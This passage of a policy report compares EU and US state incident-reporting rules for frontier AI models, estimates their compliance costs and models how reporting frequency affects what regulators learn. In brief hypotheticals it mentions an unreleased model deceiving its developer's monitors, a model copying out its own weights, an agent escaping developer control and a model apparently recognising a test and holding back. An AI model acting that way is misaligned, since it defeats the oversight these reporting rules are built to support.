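| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Incident report | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
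| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

The similarity is probably deliberate. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three laws were intentionally coordinated. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI supports the approach as "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws work as a national standard. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also supports starting with compulsory transparency, because AI changes too fast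 for detailed rules to keep up. More states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts in what it sees as an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

Matching definitions make compliance easier because a company can decide once whether an event qualifies, but it must still file a report with each state. A large developer that fails to report an incident could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation in each of the three states.

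### Duties in other countries

Rules elsewhere only partly duplicate the European reports. Since November 2025, China has required companies that run computer networks to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours. This duty covers networks in China, where the leading American chatbots are not officially available, so it matters more to Chinese providers that also sell in Europe. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to give the results to the science ministry. This is closer to a Model Report than to an incident report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a voluntary reporting scheme for the G7, in which companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they manage risk. The answers are public, so the AI Office rarely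 learns anything from them that is not in a provider's Framework.

### How many reports one breach can require

Suppose the hospital break-in from the previous section happens in 2027, and the provider discovers it on 1 March and resolves it on 10 May. The target is a hospital group, and the provider has signed the Code and counts as a large developer in all three states.

To meet every law's threshold, the attack has to be very bad. Suppose the criminals used an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) and left it unsupervised. It disrupted treatment at several hospitals, more than 50 patients suffered serious injuries, and others are still in danger. The provider then owes eight filings:

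| Due by | Filing | Recipient | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 24-hour notice | Police or another public safety authority; one notice may be enough for all three states | Disclosure of the incident, with no set contents |
| 4 March | New York report | Department of Financial Services | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use |
| 4 March | Illinois report | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description |
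| 6 March | First EU report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Dates, harm, chain of events, model involved, provider's response |
| 16 March | California report | Office of Emergency Services | The same four items as in New York |
| 3 April | Intermediate EU report | Same as first EU report | Progress and new findings |
| 1 May | Intermediate EU report | Same as first EU report | Progress and new findings |
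| 9 July | Final EU report | Same as first EU report | Root cause, patterns in monitoring data, corrective measures |

If the attack had caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the first EU report would be due on 3 March instead.

The states receive all their compulsory reports by 16 March, eight weeks before the incident ends, while the AI Office receives reports on the same breach until July. The states may never learn what caused the breach, because later amendments are optional. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a follow-up report or a technical investigation.

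After the attack, the provider would probably also have to update its Model Report for the AI Office, and it might revise its Framework. If it did, California and New York would require it to publish the revised framework within 30 days, and it could publish once for both. If it substantially changed the model by retraining it to refuse such tasks, it would also have to publish a new transparency report before releasing the new version. The internal-use summaries would continue on their usual schedule.

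### What happens when the breach is less severe

Most cyberattacks do not seriously injure 50 people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property. Suppose the same agent breaks into the hospital's network and the recovery costs $20 million, but nobody is hurt. The incident fits none of California's four categories, which New York and Illinois also use. The provider would not have to file any of the three state reports or the 24-hour notice, which is due only for a critical safety incident.

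The four EU reports probably remain, though a provider could dispute them. The Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. A provider might argue that this covers only attacks on the model, such as theft of its weights, and not attacks the model carries out. LawAI thinks the broader reading, which includes both, is better, because the guidelines mention a model copying out its own weights and the Code covers breaches that a model's involvement led to. I agree that the broader reading fits the purpose of the rules better, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

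Europe would require a report of any death the model led to. In the states, a death would probably fall outside all four categories if the criminals were still directing the agent when the patient died. If the agent had escaped its developer's control, the death would count as a loss of control, and all the state filings would be required again.

| Event | EU reports | State filings |
|---|---|---|
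| Unsupervised attack seriously injures more than 50 patients | 4 | 4 |
| Same attack costs $20 million and injures nobody | 4, or none on the narrow reading | 0 |
| One patient dies while criminals direct the agent | 4 | 0 |
| One patient dies after the developer loses control of the agent | 4 | 4 |
| Unreleased model deceives its developer's monitors and harms nobody | Probably none | 3, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

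The last case shows that the European duty does not cover everything the American ones do. The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and it is uncertain whether it covers models that a company uses only internally, whereas the state laws expressly cover internal use. Conversely, a model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations can cause an incident that is reportable in Europe but not in any of the three states.

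### Which filings are true duplicates?

Even if a report's wording is similar to another's, it is a duplicate only if its recipient could get the same facts elsewhere. How much other laws duplicate the European reports therefore depends partly on which authorities are allowed to share the information they receive.

Some filings give the same facts in a different form. The incident reports to New York and Illinois are the clearest example, because they describe the same event under the same definition and are due at the same time. New York may share incident reports with other government bodies, so Illinois could get the facts from New York. California could too, although its report is due 12 days later and may include what the developer has learned since. California has less freedom to share its reports. Its law lets it share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government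 and "appropriate state agencies", and LawAI thinks this only arguably includes other states.

The internal-use summaries overlap in the same way. On the default schedule, a developer writes four summaries a year and files each one in New York, California and Illinois, which makes twelve filings. New York may share these summaries as well, so the eight copies for California and Illinois are duplicates if the contents are identical. The states would still need a safe way to exchange them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests a platform that financial regulators already use.

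Published documents are less of a problem, because a developer can put one framework and one system card on its website for all three states. The same system card may also serve as the public summary under the Code. The main work is checking each document against several lists of requirements.

Other filings describe the same event under a different definition. The first EU report on the hospital attack would contain nearly all the facts in the state reports, but the state reports must also explain why the attack meets the test for a critical safety incident. The AI Office does not need that explanation, and a Californian official could not work it out from the EU report without knowing, for example, whether anyone was supervising the agent. Article 78 of the AI Act allows EU regulators to share confidential information with authorities abroad only under a confidentiality arrangement. Without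 one, they cannot pass on the confidential information in the EU report, so the state reports are not duplicates even where whole paragraphs match. A developer also cannot send California its EU report instead, because under SB 53 only federal rules can substitute for the state's own.

Finally, some facts go to only one authority, or only one side of the Atlantic, even when the text around them is repeated in other reports. Only the AI Office is entitled to the root cause of the hospital attack and the full test results in a Model Report. The state offices receive summaries of risk from internal use that the AI Office may never see. Illinois will require an outside auditor to assess whether a developer follows its own framework.

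By this test, at most two of the eight filings on the severe hospital attack, the reports to Illinois and California, are true duplicates. The $20 million version has no duplicates, because only the AI Office receives any filings.

The overlap could soon grow. California's governor has ordered state agencies to recommend amendments to SB 53, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers events like the July breach of Hugging Face. LawAI proposes making any autonomous cyberattack by a model reportable, whether or not it causes harm. California would learn about many more incidents, but the $20 million attack would then require five filings, or seven if New York and Illinois copied the change. LawAI would also replace the internal-use summaries with quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk, which would contain much of the same information as the Code's six-monthly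 updates.

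## What does the reporting cost?

Nobody seems to have published a cost estimate for the final Code, for SB 53, or for the laws in New York and Illinois. The existing figures come from earlier drafts, from an American proposal that never took effect, or from rules for other kinds of AI. Many governments estimate such costs with the Standard Cost Model, a Dutch method that nearly every EU country has adopted.

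### The Standard Cost Model

The model multiplies the hours a report takes by the cost of an hour's work, the number of reports a year and the number of firms that file them. The UK government's *Technical Annex* of October 2025 writes it like this:

Cost = (tariff × time) × (population × frequency)

The tariff is the hourly cost, and the population is the number of firms. If ten companies each write four reports a year, and each report takes 100 hours at €100 an hour, the total cost is €400,000 a year. Two reports a year would cost half as much if each still took 100 hours, but each might take longer because a half-yearly report has more changes to describe than a quarterly one.

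Officials then subtract the cost of "business as usual", the work that companies would do without the rule. PM&C's *Regulatory Burden Measurement Framework* (2026), the Australian government's guide to costing regulation, gives the example of a law requiring every airport to have a perimeter fence. If airports normally put up fences anyway, the law may add no cost.

For AI companies, the correction for work they would have done anyway is large and hard to estimate. Many providers tested their models and published system cards before any law required it, so only the additional work counts. But a company may test partly because it expects regulation, and it's hard to know what it would have done otherwise. The European Commission (2009) used expert judgment and interviews with businesses to set this business-as-usual share as a percentage. If experts put the share at 90% instead of 50%, the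 estimated cost of the rule falls by four-fifths.

### Estimates for other AI systems

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) published the most detailed study of the AI Act's costs, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, when the Act was still a proposal. They took a hypothetical AI system worth €170,000 and listed the tasks that five sets of requirements would involve. They gave each task a standard number of minutes and priced the time at €32 an hour. Staff time came to €10,977 a year. Extra staff, security tests and other purchases raised the total to €29,277, about 17% of the system's value. Documents and record-keeping accounted for only 37 hours of the staff time, or roughly €1,190.

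The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, soon used the study behind the 17% figure to calculate that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It pointed out that the main requirements would apply only to high-risk systems, which it estimated at about 10% of the total, and that the €31 billion left out the business-as-usual correction. The study's highest projection for 2025 was €11.4 billion, with every AI system in Europe covered. If only 10% were covered, that would fall to about €1.1 billion, and the correction would lower it further.

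The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that a company with a high-risk system would pay at most around €10,000 if it followed standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats those numbers but acknowledges that there are "no reliable calculations for compliance costs", since most of the Act did not yet apply. To get some evidence, officials surveyed companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses.

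The same document accompanied a package of proposals to simplify EU digital law. Eunews (2025) reported that lighter technical documentation and similar concessions for smaller companies would save at least €225 million a year. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) put the savings from the whole package at up to €5 billion by 2029, but much of the package concerns data and cybersecurity. Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided. Neither total can be used to work out what a Model Report costs.

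### Estimates for general-purpose models

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI policy nonprofit The Future Society, looked specifically at general-purpose models. It estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the Act, which was stricter than the other versions then under negotiation. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months of internal tests, at San Francisco salaries, followed by an outside evaluation. For documentation and a quality management system (a company's standing procedures for checking its own work), it used figures from the Commission's 2021 assessment.

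The Future Society estimated that compliance would cost about €820,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and about €1.4 million for one trained with 10²⁶, or 1.34% and 0.07% of the estimated cost of building them. Technical documentation made up at most €30,000 of either sum, enough for about eight weeks of one person's time at the lower of the two salaries it assumed. That is probably too little for a Model Report under the final Code, which includes sample outputs and a detailed argument for release. But even if documentation cost ten times as much, compliance would still cost less than 0.1% of the larger model's budget. The estimate excludes six-monthly updates and incident reports, and The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules when it published the figures.

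The US government estimated the cost of reporting in hours. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed that companies report every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, acquiring a very large computing cluster, or planning to do either within six months. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company would email the Bureau, which would reply with questions about its training plans, its security, who owned the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. The company would have 30 days to answer. If nothing had changed since its last report, it could confirm that in a short notice.

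The Bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, without a breakdown, and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. That would be about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies, or 83 hours a quarter, and 1,000 hours a year for each of five. The proposal was still unfinished in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposal lost its basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

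The nearest thing to an estimate for the Code is an informed guess about its second draft. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thought a large company that already managed its risks reasonably well would need at most one more program manager, one more lawyer and one more engineer. He made an exception for a target that tied the hours engineers spent on certain safety tests to the size of the company's biggest non-safety project. The drafters later dropped their numerical targets.

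Three people working full time put in about 5,000 hours a year, as many as the Bureau expected from the whole industry. The two figures measure different things, because Brundage counted all the work the safety rules would add, while the Bureau counted only the time spent answering a survey.

| Source | Date | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues | 2021 | AI systems in general | €29,277 a year for each €170,000 of AI, before the business-as-usual correction |
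| Commission impact assessment | 2021 | High-risk AI systems | Up to about €10,000 per company, plus verification in some cases |
| The Future Society | December 2023 | General-purpose models, under a draft of the AI Act | €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | September 2024 | The largest general-purpose models and computing clusters | 5,000 hours a year for all companies together |
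| Brundage | Early 2025 | General-purpose models with systemic risk, under the Code's second draft | Up to three extra staff at a large provider |

### A worked example

The published estimates do not separate first reports from updates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a provider has one flagship model and pays specialists €150 an hour. In one year, it files a Model Report and one six-monthly update. Even without the Code, it would have done 80% of the testing and half of the writing.

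| | Testing | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Model Report | 4,000 hours: €600,000 | 1,000 hours: €150,000 | €750,000 |
| One update | 1,500 hours: €225,000 | 300 hours: €45,000 | €270,000 |
| Whole year | €825,000 | €195,000 | €1,020,000 |
| Added by the Code | €165,000 | €97,500 | €262,500 |

For ten such providers, the added cost would be about €2.6 million a year.

If the AI Office wanted quarterly updates, the provider would have to produce two more each year. These would cost about €90,000 if the provider could reuse its earlier test results and pay only for the writing, but up to €540,000 if it had to run the tests again each time. The business-as-usual correction would not lower the higher figure much, because a company that would have tested twice a year anyway would not have tested four times. The cost of frequent reporting therefore depends heavily on how much new testing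 each report requires. The Code's allowance for reusing earlier assessments keeps the cost down when little has changed.

Either way, the cost is small for a frontier company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. For a model that costs €1 billion, the total reporting cost of €1.02 million is about 0.1% of the budget, and the part added by the Code is under 0.03%. Even if the invented hours were ten times too low, the total would be only about 1%.

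### Costs outside the formula

The Standard Cost Model was built to measure paperwork, and its users know it leaves things out. A later UK government's *Technical annex*, from July 2026, excludes second-order effects such as changes in business behaviour. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the 2021 study for counting only compliance costs and leaving out effects on small firms, prices and consumers' trust.

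**Specialists' time.** The formula prices an hour at what the company pays for it. But few people can run a good test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a provider may not be able to hire more of them quickly at any salary. In the worked example, writing takes 1,300 hours a year. That is about 2% of each person's working time if forty people share it, but about 19% if four specialists do it all, and they would probably lose that time in the weeks around a release, when the company needs them most.

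The problem is worse during incidents. Companies told the European Commission that incident response staff were spending time on reports during emergencies. In the severe hospital attack described earlier, four reports would be due within five days of the provider discovering the breach.

**Delayed releases.** If four weeks of testing postponed €40 million of sales, that sum would far exceed the staff costs in the example. But some of those sales would still be made later, and the rules are partly meant to make companies test before release. Writing the report causes less delay because the full version can sometimes follow the release.

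What a company tells a regulator could later be used against it, so its lawyers have a reason to remove doubts and speculation. A researcher might write that a model seemed to recognise a test and hold back, and the final report might mention only "limitations in the evaluation". The formula includes the lawyer's hours but not the loss of that warning. Legal caution can also affect the research. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have an incentive not to look for those properties. A reporting duty that depends on what a company finds could have a similar effect.

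**Leaks.** Brundage worried that if the AI Office insecurely stored companies' forecasts of what their models would soon be able to do, the forecasts would help hackers decide whom to attack. He wanted the EU to ask about capabilities, goals, risks and safeguards, but not about training methods or forecasts until it had shown it could protect them. He was less sure of this than of most of his recommendations. Each additional authority that receives a sensitive report is another place someone could steal it from, and the harm from a theft could easily exceed the cost of writing the report.

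**Regulators need time to read the reports.** If an official needs 80 hours to study a Model Report and 30 hours to study an update (again, invented figures), reading one of each from ten providers would take 1,100 hours, about two-thirds of a working year. This excludes time spent asking questions or checking results.

### Large and small providers

Much of the cost is fixed. In The Future Society's estimate, the largest model cost about 33 times as much to build as the smallest but only 1.7 times as much to bring into compliance. The business-as-usual correction, which excludes work a provider would do anyway, further increases the relative burden on small providers. In the worked example, a large laboratory that already tests its models would pay €262,500 a year, while a start-up that had planned no testing and no reports would pay the full €1.02 million.

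In practice, few start-ups face this cost. The Future Society's smallest model was trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so its provider would normally owe no Model Report under the final rules. Smaller firms that do exceed the threshold have lighter duties in both Europe and California. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a spending threshold, such as $1 billion a year on AI research and development, which would also exempt smaller companies.

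The alarming figures for small firms usually concern other parts of the AI Act. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* gives initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 for a 50-person company that makes a high-risk AI tool. *Making digital regulation work* estimates that following the Act's technical standards costs smaller firms about €200,000 a year, but those standards are also for high-risk systems. Neither source shows what Model Reports or the Code's incident deadlines cost, though the costs they describe may be a serious problem for the firms that pay them.

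### The argument over burden

In its response to the American proposal, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), a trade group for technology companies, argued that quarterly reporting "would impose too heavy a burden on respondents" and that the government had not justified it. It added that the estimate of 333 hours per company "vastly underestimates the time and resource intensity involved". CCIA wanted reports once or twice a year, 60 days to answer questions instead of 30, and a way for companies to confirm that a model was still in operation without describing it again. It also warned that officials would have to review large amounts of information quickly, and asked for a safer way to send it than email.

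When Microsoft and Google made similar complaints about the Code's second draft, the drafters relaxed the requirements for some routine reports but kept the six-monthly updates for the most capable models. The Future Society answered complaints about cost by calling the costs of even the strictest draft "negligible, despite very conservative assumptions".

The reply is convincing about money. The companies have a stronger argument about specialists' time, which The Future Society's percentages do not measure. Numbers would strengthen that argument further, but CCIA rejected the government's estimate of 333 hours without offering its own.

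Brundage agreed that large companies could comply, but he took the complaint about paperwork seriously. He argued that safety may get a bad name inside a company if its safety staff spend their time rewriting system cards in slightly different words. He wanted the EU to accept public documents that already cover most of the required information, with short supplements for the rest. He also suggested that outside assessors spend a week inside a company every few months and write up its compliance. The assessors would get faster with practice, and the company's researchers could go back to testing models.

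## When does an extra report tell a regulator something new?

An extra report is useful if officials learn something from it that they would otherwise have learned later or not at all. That depends on how fast models change, whether officials would have found out another way, and how much they can read. Engineers, psychologists and economists have studied similar problems in machinery, airport screening and banking.

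### How long news waits

If a provider changes its model at a random time and mentions the change in its next scheduled report, the AI Office waits an average of half the reporting interval to learn of it. The wait is almost the whole interval if the change comes the day after a report, and only a day if it comes the day before the next one. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, an engineering textbook, gives the same rule for machines. If inspections are T months apart and a failure is equally likely at any time between them, the failure goes undetected for T/2 months on average.

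A regulator therefore waits three months for news on average with six-monthly reports, and a month and a half with quarterly ones. Each further increase in frequency saves less time. Going from yearly to six-monthly reports saves three months for one extra report a year, while going from quarterly to monthly saves one month for eight extra reports.

A trigger-based report can reach the AI Office much sooner than a scheduled one, for example two weeks after an important change that the provider recognises at once. The provider also writes nothing when nothing has happened. But it may not notice that a model has learned to find flaws in software if nobody has tested for that. It may also know about a change and wrongly judge it too small to report.

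Suppose the provider recognises 80% of important changes. The other 20% produce no trigger-based report, however short the deadline. A scheduled review can find them later, so the average wait under a combined system is:

Average wait = (share recognised × reporting time) + (share missed × T/2)

| Schedule | Scheduled reports a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 2 | 3 months |
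| Every three months | 4 | 1.5 months |
| Trigger only, provider recognises every change | 0 | 0.5 months |
| Trigger only, provider recognises 80% | 0 | 0.5 months for 80% of changes; no report on the rest |
| Trigger (80%) plus six-monthly review | 2 | 1 month |
| Trigger (80%) plus quarterly review | 4 | 0.7 months |

With these numbers, a trigger plus a six-monthly review beats quarterly reports alone if the provider recognises more than 60% of important changes. But the calculation may overstate the benefit of the scheduled review, because it assumes that the review finds everything the provider missed, and the same staff running the same tests may miss the same thing again.

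Scheduled checks are most useful when a problem exists for a long time before anyone sees its effects. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* analyses systems that show symptoms some time after they fail, so that only an inspection can reveal the failure before then. In March, an AI model might gain the ability to break into company networks when its provider connects it to a new tool, but nobody might use it that way until September. A review in June could find the problem before there was an incident to report.

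In control engineering, Åström and Bernhardsson's *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* gives a mathematical comparison of measuring simple systems at fixed intervals and measuring them when a signal passes a limit. Measuring on events can keep such a system much closer to its target with the same average number of measurements. But Meister, Aurzada and colleagues (2023), in *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system*, proved that fixed intervals do better in one type of network once it has enough members, even if every message arrives. They also cite earlier work in which event-based control did worse once too many messages were lost.

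Lost messages are the closest parallel to changes that a provider fails to report. The result about large networks probably matters less to the AI Office, because it supervises only a few companies and they do not have to coordinate. Meister and colleagues also assume that each member of the network continuously monitors its own state, which most AI providers cannot do with their models.

### How much officials can read

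Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports, of which 10 describe a real danger. An official skims them all and sets some aside for close study. She catches 8 of the 10 that matter (80%) and wrongly sets aside 99 of the other 990 (10%), so only about 7% of the 107 reports she sets aside matter. If the agency halves the number of uninformative reports it receives, she wrongly sets aside about 50, and the share that matter rises to about 14%.

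She catches eight dangers either way, but the smaller pile takes about half as long to study. The difference is greater if her colleagues have time for only 50 reports. If they choose those at random, they will reach about four of the eight dangers in the larger pile and seven in the smaller one.

The 80% may also be too optimistic, because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people's miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Training doesn't remove the effect, according to studies of radiologists and American airport screeners cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. An official can reread a long report and ask questions, so her miss rate may be lower than a baggage screener's. And halving the number of uninformative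 reports in the example would raise the share that matter only from 1% to 2%, which may be too little to make her more alert.

Hospitals have a similar problem with automatic alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 found mainly negative effects and 14 found positive ones. Some staff ignored alarms or turned them off. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, set out two possible causes: people may have too much to process, or they may stop responding to alerts they have seen many times. Officials who are overloaded need fewer or shorter reports, but if they have stopped paying attention to familiar text, it may be enough for the provider to put everything new on the first page.

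In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulated a supervisor that received about 42 reports a month from users, organised testing events and experts, but could handle only half the work. Two of the three work at the European Commission's research centre. The supervisor's backlog grew steadily when it took reports in order of arrival. When it took the highest-priority reports first, the average potential damage in the reports it handled was about three times as high as when it took them in order of arrival.

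In a further simulation, choosing by priority led the supervisor to neglect ordinary users' reports. Those users then reported less, and the kinds of problem they usually noticed became more common again. But Cebrian and colleagues assumed that experts report more damaging problems than users do, so the simulation can't test whether that is true. They also let the supervisor know each report's priority before dealing with it, though a real official has to read at least part of a report to find out how serious it is.

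The volume of scheduled reports from AI providers should be manageable. Ten providers sending quarterly updates would produce 40 a year. At the 30 hours per update assumed in the earlier cost example, that would take 1,200 hours, less than one person's working year. Officials are more likely to have trouble finding the important parts of each report. Ten Model Reports with 200 sample outputs each would give them 2,000 samples, and a single worrying one would be easy to miss.

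### Copies and independent sources

Suppose the AI Office has two sources of information about a model, such as the provider's own tests and an outside evaluator's, and each misses 20% of problems. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss a given problem only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the second source is a copy of the provider's report, the two together still miss 20%, because the copy omits the same problems.

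Most real sources are somewhere in between. Suppose neither the provider nor the evaluator can detect 10% of problems, perhaps because they use the same public tests, and their mistakes on the rest are unrelated. Each still misses 20% overall, but together they miss about 11%, instead of the 4% they would miss if all their mistakes were unrelated. An outside evaluator is therefore much more useful if it uses different methods and has direct access to the model than if it only reviews the provider's results.

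A copy can still help if it gets a second reader. The AI Office might overlook a warning that a Californian official would spot, although neither could find something the provider had left out. A second reader helps most if the two read separately. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports tests of several ways to help people find rare targets. Having two people search together did not increase the number they found. Only giving people short periods in which targets were common, with feedback on their answers, did so, and it also led to more false alarms.

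All eight filings on the severe hospital attack described earlier would come from the same company, and probably from the same investigation. If the company's staff misunderstood how the attack began, every authority would receive the same mistake. A report from the hospital's own security team would be more informative than a ninth filing by the provider.

### Crying wolf

The analysis so far has treated the number of uninformative reports as fixed. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) explains why companies might deliberately send uninformative reports. He models a bank that must report suspected money laundering. The bank can pay to examine a transfer, which gives it an imperfect indication of whether the money is dirty. It then decides whether to file a report. The government investigates, usually more thoroughly if the bank has filed one, and fines the bank if it proves laundering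 that the bank did not report.

The model has five main assumptions:

- A report is crude. The bank cannot convey everything it knows, so the government responds only to whether there is a report.
- The government fines the bank for staying silent about a crime but not for reporting an innocent customer.
- The bank is never certain whether a transfer is criminal.
- It has two jobs, examining transfers and reporting them, and both cost money.
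- Nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew when it made its decision.

To illustrate the incentives with invented numbers, suppose 1% of transfers are criminal and the bank's indication is right 90% of the time. Examining a transfer costs €50 and reporting it costs €100. The government uncovers 10% of the laundering the bank does not report.

If the fine is below about €68,000, the bank saves money by not examining transfers. Between €68,000 and about €890,000, it examines them and reports only the suspicious ones, which is what the government wants. Above €890,000, it reports everything, because even a transfer that looks innocent has about a 0.11% chance of being criminal, and the expected fine for not reporting it exceeds €100. The government then knows no more about which transfers to investigate than if it had received no reports, even though the bank has paid to examine and report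 them all.

Making reports cheaper can have the same effect. If software cut the cost of a report to €5, the bank would examine nothing if the fine were below €55,000 and would examine and report every transfer if it were above that, so no level of fine would produce useful reports. Regulators who introduce short forms and automatic filing should therefore check that companies still have a reason to be selective.

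Takáts suggests lower fines, a period free of fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. He also concludes that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more and the bank will already face a higher risk of getting caught. Evidence from banks is mixed. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections in Italy led to more reports, and not just more poor ones. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) concluded that Italian bankers probably do file needless reports.

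### Would AI providers cry wolf?

Some of Takáts's assumptions fit AI providers well. Providers are often uncertain whether an incident meets the legal test, and they have to look for problems as well as report them. State laws penalize companies for failing to report an incident but impose no comparable fine for an unnecessary report.

Other assumptions in the model fit badly. A Model Report is far more detailed than a bank's three-page form, and officials can ask the provider how worried it is. They can also check its judgment later, because test results and logs are usually still available. California's short incident reports are closer to the crude reports in the model. Very long reports could cause a similar problem if readers can't tell which risks the provider takes seriously. Takáts thinks this may have happened with the annual reports of large American companies, whose average length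 grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000.

The number of doubtful cases each company sees matters more than the small number of AI providers, since the banking model has only one bank. A bank processes huge numbers of transfers. An AI provider has few serious incidents but a huge number of conversations, so a very low reporting threshold could soon put it in a similar position. Of the one million real ChatGPT conversations that Cebrian and colleagues used, about 152,000 were marked as toxic. Nobody proposes reporting all such conversations to a regulator, but a duty to report every suspicious use or loosely defined near miss could produce a flood of reports.

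With few providers, officials can more easily respond to one that sends too many trivial reports. They can telephone the company, which has reason to listen because it will deal with the same officials for years.

The biggest difference is that a bank reports on its customers, while an AI provider reports on itself. Takáts treats banks as honest informants, but an AI provider that reports an incident may invite an investigation, a lawsuit or bad publicity. These add to the cost of reporting, and in his model a higher cost raises the fine needed to get any useful reports. If the chance of discovery is 10%, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is an expected loss of $100,000, which a company with over $500 million in revenue could easily accept. So far, under-reporting looks like a greater danger than over-reporting. OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, and there is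 no sign that AI regulators are receiving too many reports about trivial events.

Reporting fees and lower fines would therefore be poor remedies for AI at present. A promise not to punish providers for honest mistakes that they report promptly seems more useful, since it would make coming forward less risky. Providers could also rank their incidents by seriousness, so that doubtful reports would not distract regulators from urgent ones.

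### When writing a report makes a company look

Some of a report's benefit does not depend on anyone reading it. In Takáts's model, a fine above the lower limit makes the bank examine transfers it would otherwise ignore. AI companies may respond the same way. If a provider has to state how well its model performs on a new hacking test, someone has to run the test and may find a problem that the provider can fix before release.

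A reporting requirement makes a company investigate only if the company cannot complete the report without doing so. Takáts assumes that a bank must examine a transfer before reporting it, because the form asks for details. A question such as "What is your approach to cybersecurity?" does not require any investigation, because an employee can copy last year's answer. California's internal-use summaries have a similar weakness, since they cover only the assessments a developer chooses to carry out. Some outside checking is also necessary. In Takáts's model, the bank examines transfers because it fears that the government will find what it missed.

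Repeated safety reviews can become routine. Suppose a model has eight undiscovered problems, and each review uses new tests that find half of those remaining. The first three reviews will find four, two and one. If the company instead repeats the same tests on an unchanged model, the second and third reviews may find nothing new. The people writing the report also need enough authority to act on what they find. If they cannot delay a release or get an engineer to fix a weakness, they have little reason to look hard the next time.

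### When more frequent reports are worth the cost

Kaio and Osaki (1988) describe the basic trade-off for machines. Frequent inspections cost more, but with infrequent ones the machine stays broken for longer. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* therefore looks for the schedule with the lowest total of the two costs. If a report costs c, important changes happen λ times a month, and each month of delay does v worth of harm, the average monthly cost of reporting every T months is:

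c/T + λvT/2

The cost is lowest when the interval between reports is T = √(2c/λv). Because of the square root, the best interval halves if the harm from delay quadruples or the cost of a report falls to a quarter.

In the earlier cost example, an update cost €270,000 with new tests and €45,000 if the provider only had to write it. Suppose one important change happens each year. Moving from six-monthly to quarterly reports adds two updates and brings the news forward by a month and a half on average. The table shows how harmful each month of delay must be for the change to pay for itself:

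| | Update with new tests | Written update only |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger-based reports | €360,000 | €60,000 |
| Provider already reports 80% of changes promptly | €1.8 million | €300,000 |

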